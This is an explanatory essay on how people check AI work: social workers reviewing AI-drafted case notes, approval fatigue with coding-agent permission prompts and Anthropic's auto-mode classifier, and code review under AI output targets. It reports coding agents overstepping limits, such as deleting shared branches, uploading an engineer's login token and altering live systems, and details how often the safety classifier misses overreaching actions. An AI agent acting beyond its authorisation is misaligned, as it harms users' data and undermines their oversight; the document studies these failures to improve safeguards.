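If the council counts the full 40 minutes per note as time saved and fills the resulting 6 hours 40 minutes a week with new cases, a worker who checks each note for 15 minutes will be two and a half hours behind every week. A colleague who skims each note for two minutes will be 20 minutes behind and will look more productive. The slower check may well be worth the time if a false statement could affect where a child lives.

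Bruff heard of junior managers who, once their staff had the tool, set a minimum number of people for them to see each week. At one council that had bought a tool to clear its backlog, social workers got through many more cases but still worked long hours and had poor-quality contact with clients. At another, which wanted to improve work-life balance, staff were enthusiastic about going home on time. Morgan has ruled out giving his staff more cases and accepts that checking a note carefully may sometimes take as long as writing it. Parker argues that councils should protect the time saved so that social workers can use it for reviewing.

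Research in Practice's interviews with councils suggest that AI moves some of a social worker's time from entering information to checking it, so the net saving still needs measuring. Even if AI does save time, families may not get more of it, because social workers who work 45 hours a week may work shorter hours instead. Shorter hours would still be a benefit, but not the one councils usually promise.

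Official announcements still lead with gross time savings. Potter's headline attributes a saving of 225,000 hours a year to social care in Lancashire, but the council's estimate covers generative AI across all its services. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) reports that a pilot in Swindon cut the time to write up an assessment from 4 hours to 1.5. It gives neither an error rate nor the share of the 1.5 hours spent on checking.

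The Swindon pilot also cut the average assessment conversation from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes. The department presents this as a success that lets staff spend more time caring for people. It may be, if the lost hour was mostly typing and repetition. But social workers learn what someone needs from these conversations, and a count of hours saved doesn't show whether the shorter ones missed something important.

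### Statutory assessments

Councils disagree about whether to allow the tools in statutory work, which the law requires councils to do and which can determine what care a person gets. Some ban the tools from statutory assessments, safeguarding and decisions about a person's mental capacity, and allow them only for lower-stakes work or meetings between professionals. Others allow them in statutory work if the client consents and the social worker reviews the draft. Dumfries and Galloway chose to start with adult protection, partly because the work was statutory and complex.

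The argument for a ban is that errors in these records do the most damage. Bruff pointed out that records can become evidence in court, and that nobody has settled how much weight a judge should give to one that AI helped to write. It is also unclear who would be accountable for a wrong decision based on an AI error. A ban would avoid relying on exhausted social workers to notice sentences the AI had invented.

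But a ban also gives up the largest time savings, since statutory assessments are among the longest documents social workers write. It may also be hard to enforce. Bruff described "shadow adoption", in which social workers use tools outside any official pilot, such as a Copilot licence that covers the whole council. A council that bans the tools without reducing the paperwork could see more shadow adoption, with drafts coming from software nobody has assessed for social work.

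Neither policy has much evidence behind it. The interviews show that both exist, but they don't compare the accuracy of the resulting records. Until someone does, a ban is easier to defend for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as removing a child from home, than for all statutory documents. Permitting AI use also depends on giving social workers enough time to review what it writes.

Meetings that include police complicate either policy. Some police forces prohibit AI transcription in meetings with social workers and children, so a social worker may be allowed to record one child protection meeting but not the next. In November 2026, the Department for Education published the first national guidance for England, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care*. It is non-statutory, so councils keep much of their discretion. Isabelle Trowler, the department's chief social worker, said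 at the launch that organisations "must take responsibility" for governing AI and supporting its use. That would take some of the burden off the person who signs the notes.

### Doctors' notes and editing over time

Doctors use similar tools, often called AI scribes. British doctors have some protection that social workers lack, because the medicines regulator treats transcription tools in healthcare as clinical devices and specific guidance covers which ones staff may use. The University of Oxford says research on the longer-term effects of AI scribes is scarce, and warns against looking only at early time savings and user satisfaction. Its researchers plan to watch general practitioners use the tools and to compare doctors' notes with AI-generated ones.

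That comparison could show which errors the drafts contain. Researchers would need a further step to find out how many of those errors busy doctors miss, and whether doctors review less carefully as they get used to the tool. Research in Practice cites studies of office workers suggesting that trust in AI output affects how long people spend editing and checking it.

Counting edits will not show whether social workers are checking less carefully, because they may edit less as the drafts improve. Morgan said new users of Magic Notes may have to rewrite whole notes, but that the tool adapts to their style if they do so inside it. Suppose 100 early drafts contain 30 errors and the user corrects 24, leaving six. Six months later, 100 drafts contain 15 errors and the user corrects eight, leaving seven. The drafts have half as many errors and the user makes a third as many corrections, but the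 final notes are slightly worse.

When someone at the webinar asked whether better tools would make staff complacent, Morgan answered that good quality assurance must prevent it. In Dumfries and Galloway, line managers check that notes are personal to the child or family and don't look as though AI wrote them. These checks can catch stock phrases and cold language, but a manager who wasn't at the meeting will find it much harder to catch a plausible detail that the AI made up. Removing the signs of AI authorship also works against the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal to make AI-generated records easy to identify.

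A manager could catch invented details by comparing a sample of notes with their transcripts. The council has Beam delete transcripts within 90 days, which protects families' privacy but means the manager would have to compare them before then. If a family disputes a note a year later, there will be no transcript to check it against.

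## Permission prompts in coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that writes code, runs commands and changes files over many steps. Programmers who use one may have to approve each step before it happens, whereas social workers check an AI's draft once it is complete. The agent shows the proposed command and waits for a yes or no. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the coding agent Claude Code in manual mode stops for approval before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system).

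Reviewing the finished code can't replace these prompts, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the program. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents inside the company. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code store. Others uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster and tried to alter a live database.

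The prompts are also a nuisance. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and one said an agent hardly saves time if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Claude Code users can avoid prompts by clicking "don't ask again", writing a standing rule that allows a type of command, or starting a session in a mode that bypasses almost every check. They can also run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do little damage. That is safer, but someone has to configure it, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

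Users who leave permission prompts on may stop reading them. Approval fatigue is a decline in attention to these prompts after many harmless requests. It resembles alert fatigue in hospital doctors, except that the programmer is letting an agent proceed rather than dismissing a warning about their own action.

### How often users approve

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

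Standing rules remove many of the remaining prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. According to Anthropic, 5% had a rule allowing any command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python. A rule for Python allows almost anything, because Python will run whatever program the agent writes.

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, just as a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are. Users' own accounts are better evidence. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners about permissions, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought because they were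 "in a rush to deliver something". Salerno and colleagues conclude that a tool should not treat repeated approval as evidence that the user wants to allow the same action in future.

Careful programmers also approve agent actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

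Developers who knew about the danger weren't more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavy use could otherwise have explained it, since heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also face more prompts. Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own habits.

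### One dangerous command per session

To test this habit, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

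The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier for agents' actions blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. It allowed six that the testers refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

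If either the tester or the classifier could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%, so adding the human tester raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only six of the 116 (5.2%) that it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands probably looked harmless, so both missed them.

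Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Approval fatigue would produce this drop, but people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue can't fully explain these approvals, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

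At these rates, prompts are a slow way to stop dangerous commands. If one command in 5,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes two seconds, a programmer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands will spend about 20 hours answering prompts for each one stopped. A programmer who catches 5% will spend about 56 hours.

### How auto mode works

On 24 March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative to permission prompts, at first as a preview for Team plan customers. In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. It checks what the agent is about to do, unlike the misuse filters that frustrated security researchers, which check what people ask for.

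Claude Code can read and search files without review by the classifier. It can also edit files inside the project without review, because programmers can inspect and undo those edits with version control. The classifier reviews web requests, the use of outside services, changes to files elsewhere on the computer and most shell commands. A narrow standing rule can still let a command through without review, but auto mode suspends broad rules such as the one for Python.

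The review has two stages. A fast first stage leans towards blocking and gives only a yes or no. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also let a few more dangerous actions through.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. It has instructions to treat anything the user hasn't asked for as unauthorised. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tried to delete them from the shared server. Auto mode would block this, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

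When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Bainbridge's warning about process operators applies, because the user takes over just when the work has gone wrong. Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026). A programmer running several agents may need time to work out what this one was doing.

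Anthropic made auto mode generally available on 10 July. On 14 August, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans, except for people who had already chosen another setting. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps on those plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), last checked on 12 November, lists it as the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan. Exceptions include organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law, where sessions start in manual mode.

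### The classifier's own mistakes

Among 10,000 actions from Claude Code sessions at Anthropic, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. To measure misses, the company collected 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to.

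An outside test in April produced far worse results. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but left the limits vague. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. Among the actions the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

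Ji and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases and don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. The safety company Apollo Research tested it with artificial attacks, and later changes cut its miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%. Catch rates of 89%, 83% and 19% for versions of the same system show that results depend heavily on the choice of test. The testers' 13.6% figure likewise applies to one set of commands in one setting.

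Anthropic also compared harm in real use between sessions with manual approval and sessions in auto mode. Between May and June 2026, its safety systems flagged some sessions for review, and a model graded each one for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

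Auto mode was optional at the time, so these sessions were not randomly assigned to one mode or the other. Some programmers turned auto mode off for their riskiest work. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he does this when a session touches live infrastructure, and verifies each action by hand. If others do the same, sessions with manual approval will contain more serious harm even if people review them well.

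The comparison also leaves out sessions that Anthropic's systems didn't flag, and Anthropic hasn't published how often they flag sessions in each mode. Suppose there are 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto-mode sessions. At the published rates, serious harm would occur in 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto-mode sessions, so auto mode would look slightly worse.

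### Paid testers and working programmers

Working programmers may do better than the testers, mainly because the testers had no project of their own to lose. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and could reasonably assume that a destructive command would hurt nobody. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and more than three-quarters said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. On the other hand, people who know that someone is evaluating them may take more care than usual.

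Working programmers probably catch more than the testers' 13.6% of dangerous commands, but nobody has measured how many more. Even at three times the testers' rate, they would stop only about 41%, less than half the classifier's rate on the same commands. The experiment is therefore fairly strong evidence that the classifier catches obvious dangers better than people who approve commands out of habit. It can't show how the classifier compares with a programmer who reads each command slowly because a live database is at stake.

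Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since people get more work out of an agent that rarely stops. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which are batches of code changes submitted for review. In a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and commentator Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't keep them safe. But he points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results.

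### What the prompt shows

A typical prompt shows a single line of code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how agents ask for approval and finds that prompts for single commands, the most common type, give people the least information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision.

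Sometimes even an expert could not tell from the command alone whether to approve it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a routine command that clears old build files and then rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project, so the prompt would look the same whether the command removes only temporary files or the source code and its history.

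Wu, Chen and colleagues built a system that first runs each command in a sealed environment and records its effects. An AI reviewer then reads a short report of those effects and keeps or undoes them. They tested the system in Claude Code, in place of the built-in classifier, on tasks in which ordinary tools secretly deleted or overwrote files. Harm fell from 62.7% of tasks to 6.9%, and on a broader set of tasks it fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. Both arrangements used an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so these are not the error rates of Anthropic's own classifier.

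These reviewers were all AI models, but people also struggle to judge commands whose effects are hidden. A programmer who is told that a command will replace the source code with a blank file can see what to object to. A survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues provides slight evidence for this. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands and some other risky actions without close review.

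People did much better than Anthropic's testers in an experiment that used plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of errands and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who reviewed every action themselves blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the tasks required.

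Plain language alone may not raise a programmer's catch rate from 13.6% to 59.6%, because the two tests differed in other ways. More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulation were out of bounds, so participants had reason to stay alert, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones. Yan's session was also short. A second group in the simulation received only ten prompts each because a model approved the other eight actions, and that group blocked 53.9%. Fewer prompts did not make these people more careful, at least before they had time to tire.

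A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40%. In 114 of their 140 rules, they told the assistant to ask each time, and they then approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions it asked about. Yan concludes that people like to keep their options open, so they write rules that leave the decision for later. Claude Code users with broad rules for Python have the opposite problem, because they decide too much in advance.

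### Plans and single commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes in plan mode, compared with 3% of ordinary permission requests. In this mode, the agent studies the task and describes the changes it intends to make before it edits anything. Plans come up less often than permission requests, and they describe the work in terms of what the user wants. A programmer who can't tell what a line of code will delete may still notice that a plan won't do what they wanted.

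The 39% doesn't measure how well people detect danger, though. To reject a plan, the user chooses to keep planning and tells Claude what to change, so many rejections may mean that the programmer prefers another design or has thought of something to add. Users probably have more reasons to revise a plan than to refuse a command, even when they read both carefully. Still, the figure is good evidence that they continue to exercise some judgement.

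Reviewing the plan also can't replace reviewing the actions, because a sound plan to update a database can still lead to a command that deletes part of it. In Claude Code, the first option for approving a plan normally switches the session to auto mode, so the user judges the aim and method, and the classifier checks the individual steps. This division seems sensible, but neither Anthropic's tester experiment nor its comparison of flagged sessions measured how well the combination works.

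Experienced users seem to arrive at something similar on their own. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. As people gained experience, they let the agent run longer without approving each step, but they also interrupted it more often. However, interrupting takes attention, and Wu, Wermke and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom compensated with other safeguards.

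### High-stakes changes

Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves, instead of relying on auto mode, when making high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. It also concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. It claims that the classifier does better than people typically do when they respond to the prompts.

Some customers follow this advice. Vorwerck also interviewed Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro. Zhou uses auto mode for all his coding but switches it off when Claude reviews a colleague's work, so that he can read each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Like Kunsman, both have decided in advance where a mistake would do the most harm, and they save their attention for those places.

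Switching back to manual mode for a whole session also brings back all the routine prompts and the fatigue they cause. Anthropic offers a narrower option, a rule that makes Claude Code ask a person about one type of command while auto mode handles the rest. A programmer could set this rule for pushing code to a shared server, for example, and would then see a few prompts a day instead of hundreds. But a simple rule matches only the beginning of a command, so a push written in a slightly different form can go through without a prompt.

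Willison prefers to deny an agent access to data and tools with which it could do harm. An agent without a password for the live database can't delete it, whether or not anyone reads the prompt. Organisations can also forbid certain commands, and Claude Code applies those rules before it runs the classifier. These limits take time to set up, and they get in the way when a task needs the database. Someone then has to decide whether to give the agent access, but this is one decision about the whole task, and a person can make it before the work starts.

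## Code review at a firm that ordered output doubled

Permission prompts cover what a coding agent does while it works, and code review comes afterwards. A programmer submits changes as a pull request. A colleague reads them, asks for any corrections and approves them, and someone then merges them into the shared program. Review catches faults, and it also spreads knowledge, because at least two people then understand the new code.

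AI speeds up writing code much more than reading it. Suppose a programmer needs six hours to write a change and a colleague needs one hour to review it. If everyone reviews as many changes as they write, each change takes seven hours of work, so each person produces five changes in a 35-hour week. If AI cuts the writing to two hours, each change takes three hours and each person produces nearly twelve a week. Each person then spends nearly twelve hours a week on review, up from five. A programmer whose employer counts only finished changes can produce even more by reviewing less.

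In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), a survey of developers, 84.3% of frequent AI users said AI had not reduced the time they spent on reviews. One complained that AI-generated code "unfairly puts more onus on code reviewers".

### How output doubled

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there, from January 2024 to April 2026. The company, which the paper doesn't name, paid for AI coding tools without limits, so AI had a better chance of raising output there than at most firms.

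In the first four months of 2025, active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026 they averaged 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Other changes at the company could have caused some of that increase, and nobody had assigned AI to developers at random. Because developers started using AI at different times, he and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting, then adjusted for the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same.

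For example, if one developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while those colleagues go from 20 to 24, their output has grown by factors of 1.5 and 1.2. Dividing 1.5 by 1.2 gives 1.25, so the method attributes a 25% increase to AI. This is right only if, without AI, the developer's output would have grown by the same factor as the colleagues'. Output was roughly flat in the months before developers started using AI, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

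By this method, output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with further use, reaching 1.46 times the earlier level by April 2026. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing, though productive people may also use AI more. Two stricter methods put the average gain at only about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The size of the gain is less certain than its direction, and He and colleagues think the stricter methods understate it because few developers without AI remained for comparison by early 2026.

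The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Developers therefore reached the target by writing more code, which had to be reviewed, rather than by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

### More approvals without comment

Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, because the company also had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median pull request was also 74% longer, so a reviewer who read everything would have read roughly three and a half times as many lines.

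The company dealt with most of the extra load by having AI programs review code. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026, and the table applies these percentages to both numbers.

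| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. Some of those may have been safe to leave to software, since the company had started to approve certain changes automatically. He and colleagues don't report how many faults the automated review tools caught, and they note that research on such tools is only beginning. If the AI that reviews code tends to miss the same faults as the AI that writes it, a high rate of automated review protects less than it seems to.

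The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The most likely reason is that reviewers had no more attention to give. Some of these approvals may still have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong, and automated reviewers may already have raised the minor points.

Reviewers don't seem to have trusted AI-written code more than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests the company had labelled as AI-authored with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the order to double output, the AI-authored ones were about as likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments. They also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. The AI-authored ones may have involved harder tasks, which could explain the extra time. Still,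 these figures fit a general shortage of reviewing time better than they fit automation bias.

At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took more than about 66 hours from the first saved work to merging. That figure fell in early 2026, mainly because more changes were merged without human review. Among pull requests that got a written comment, the slowest tenth still took more than about 73 hours, compared with 63 before the surge.

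An engineer who spent an afternoon reviewing a colleague's code added nothing to their own count of merged pull requests. That gave everyone a reason to hurry reviews. But the study has no comparison company that adopted AI without a target, so it can't show whether the target made reviews less thorough or the volume of code would have done so anyway. He and colleagues advise firms to set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and to decide in advance which changes can be merged without human review.

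### Reverted changes and slower harms

Developers can revert a merged change that causes trouble by undoing it with another pull request. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly over the period, and developers who started using AI did not revert a larger share of changes. This is evidence that speed does not always damage quality, because developers would have had to undo more changes if thinner reviews had let through many obviously broken ones.

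A steady share of reverts can still mean more failures. He and colleagues estimate that at April 2026 levels of AI use, a developer made 1.8 times as many pull requests as without AI and 1.4 times as many reverts. If one in 100 pull requests used to be a revert, the developer would now make 1.4 reverts in 180. If each revert marks a failure, the program breaks 40% more often, even though the share of reverts falls from 1% to 0.8%.

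Bug fixes per developer rose even faster, to 2.6 times the earlier number. AI may have helped clear a backlog of old bugs, or developers may have been fixing new ones that AI introduced. In the two weeks after submitting an AI-authored change, a developer was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code store. That is mildly reassuring, but He and colleagues could not see which files each fix touched.

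Reverts mostly reveal faults that someone notices soon. A security flaw can go unnoticed until an attacker finds it, and code that nobody understands may work well until someone has to change it. Having fewer human readers makes both problems more likely, because at most one person understands a change that only its author has seen, and perhaps nobody does if AI wrote it and the author skimmed it.

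Evidence on these slower harms is mixed. He and colleagues cite their own earlier study of open-source projects, in which an AI coding tool brought a brief increase in speed and a lasting increase in code complexity. They also cite a controlled experiment in which programmers found code that others had written with AI no harder to extend than code written without it. Their study of the company rules out a sudden collapse in quality, but 28 months of pull requests can't show how much work the code will take to maintain.

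### From coding activity to releases

Merged code may still need a lot of work before customers can use it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Slow review could explain a gap like this. If a team that used to write and review 100 changes a week now writes 280 but can review only 130, it can merge only 30% more.

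That team would also add 150 unread changes to its queue every week, and its managers would soon have to hire reviewers, slow the writers or relax the review. The company that He and colleagues studied relaxed the review. Developers there still merged 85% of their pull requests in April 2026, down from 91%, so review did not hold back most of the extra code. If releases at a firm like this grow more slowly than code output, the gap must arise mainly after merging, or each release must contain more changes.

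Testing, design decisions and fixed release dates can all hold up a release even if review is instant. Some of the extra code may also have little value to customers. Review probably explains more of the gap at firms that require a person to review every change, but neither study tests this. To test it, researchers would need to track the same projects from writing through review and merging to release, and see where changes wait.

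### Amazon's usage targets

Amazon set targets for developers' use of AI as well as for what they produce with it. TechRadar's *Amazon workers are apparently 'tokenmaxxing' AI platforms to hit arbitrary usage targets* reports that the company wanted four in five developers to use AI every week. Amazon also ranked staff by how many tokens they used (tokens are the small units of text that AI models process). Some employees reportedly ran needless AI tasks to raise their totals. Amazon told staff that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several worried that managers watched the counts anyway, according to Fortune (2026).

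A usage target discourages people from ignoring the tool, but it gives them no reason to check the tool's work. It can also penalise people who rightly decide that AI won't help. In October, Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, called measures such as token use and the number of code changes "deeply flawed", but said they correlate well with results. The memo also tells engineers that work which doesn't benefit from AI is "a finding, not a failing", as Neely (2026) points out in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*. But it recommends watching the teams with the lowest AI use, so an engineer with a sound reason for not using AI may still appear slow to adopt it.

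### The disputed approval rule

In March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* described an internal briefing note by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president. According to the article, the note said that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. It also listed new uses of generative AI among the factors behind a series of incidents.

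Amazon denies introducing such a rule. It told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon said publicly that none of the recent incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

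Other reports describe a broader rule. NDTV, citing Business Insider, says Treadwell announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to document each change, pass automated checks and get two people to review it. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Treadwell planned to add "controlled friction" to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon's public statement doesn't mention the two-reviewer rule. Both accounts could be true if the rule covered every change to those systems, whether or not AI had helped.

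Amazon does confirm adding one human check after an earlier incident: mandatory peer review for access to live systems. In December 2025, according to the Financial Times, an AI coding tool deleted and rebuilt part of a cloud service, interrupting it for 13 hours. Amazon blamed badly configured access controls rather than AI.

### When senior approval adds judgement

A senior engineer adds judgement by knowing something the author and the AI don't. Someone who knew the wiki was out of date could have stopped the engineer who followed its advice. But a rule for AI-assisted changes might have missed that case, because the engineer took advice from AI but didn't use its code, and might not have thought to declare it.

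Such a rule can also cover too many changes. By the end of He and colleagues' study, about 90% of pull requests were AI-authored, so the rule would have applied to nearly all of them. Suppose a senior engineer approves the work of eight juniors who each submit ten changes a week. At 15 minutes per change, the reviews take 20 hours a week. If AI doubles the juniors' output, they take 40, and the senior engineer has to let changes wait or approve them at a glance. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, reports that Amazon's own top security engineer considers human approval unreliable when people have to give it repeatedly.

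Limiting extra review to critical systems makes better use of senior engineers' time, because mistakes there do the most damage. Two reviewers may still catch little more than one if each relies on the other. Amazon has not published how many changes the extra reviewers rejected or how long changes waited, so outsiders can't tell how much judgement those reviewers added.

Adding reviewers also can't help if engineers can bypass review. NDTV reports that the outage on 5 March, which led to 6.3 million lost orders, followed a change deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, quoting Business Insider, reports that in some failures an existing two-person rule was "either lacking or bypassed". In such cases, software that blocks unapproved changes would help more than a stricter rule.

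Amazon could also limit the damage from mistakes that reviewers miss. It acknowledges that its systems let one user error affect more than it should have. It could release each change to 1% of customers first and undo it automatically if orders fell. That wouldn't catch a hidden security flaw, but it could stop a faulty checkout page from reaching everyone, without giving senior engineers more code to read.

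## Experiments that make people think before accepting AI advice

A hurried code reviewer can approve a change with one click, and a programmer can let an agent's command through just as easily. Some researchers have tried to make approval harder with cognitive forcing, an interface step meant to make people think for themselves before they accept AI advice. For example, a program might hold back its answer until the user has given their own. The step deliberately slows people down, in the hope that they will use the extra time to think.

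### From diagnostic pauses to AI advice

Forcing steps, which make people think before they decide, come from medicine, where many wrong diagnoses result from hasty reasoning rather than ignorance. A step can be a checklist, a pause before the diagnosis becomes final, or a requirement to rule out an alternative first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) cite evidence that these steps, taken at the moment of decision, improve diagnosis more than courses on reasoning errors do. They applied the method to AI advice.

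Other medical evidence is less encouraging. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, randomly assigned doctors and medical students to solve ten short cases with or without the SLOW checklist, which prompted them to ask whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. The checklist group solved an average of 2.8 cases and the other group 3.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 76 of about 300 volunteers gave usable answers, so the trial could have missed a small benefit, but the most favourable end of its 95% confidence interval is an improvement of less than half a case.

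The checklist group didn't take significantly longer either, and O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether people just clicked through the checklist. In separate interviews, doctors and students who tried it liked it and seemed to think more carefully. People can therefore value a forcing step that doesn't measurably improve their accuracy.

### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues analysed answers from 199 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten options. A simulated AI suggested swaps, but in a quarter of the meals it misidentified the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

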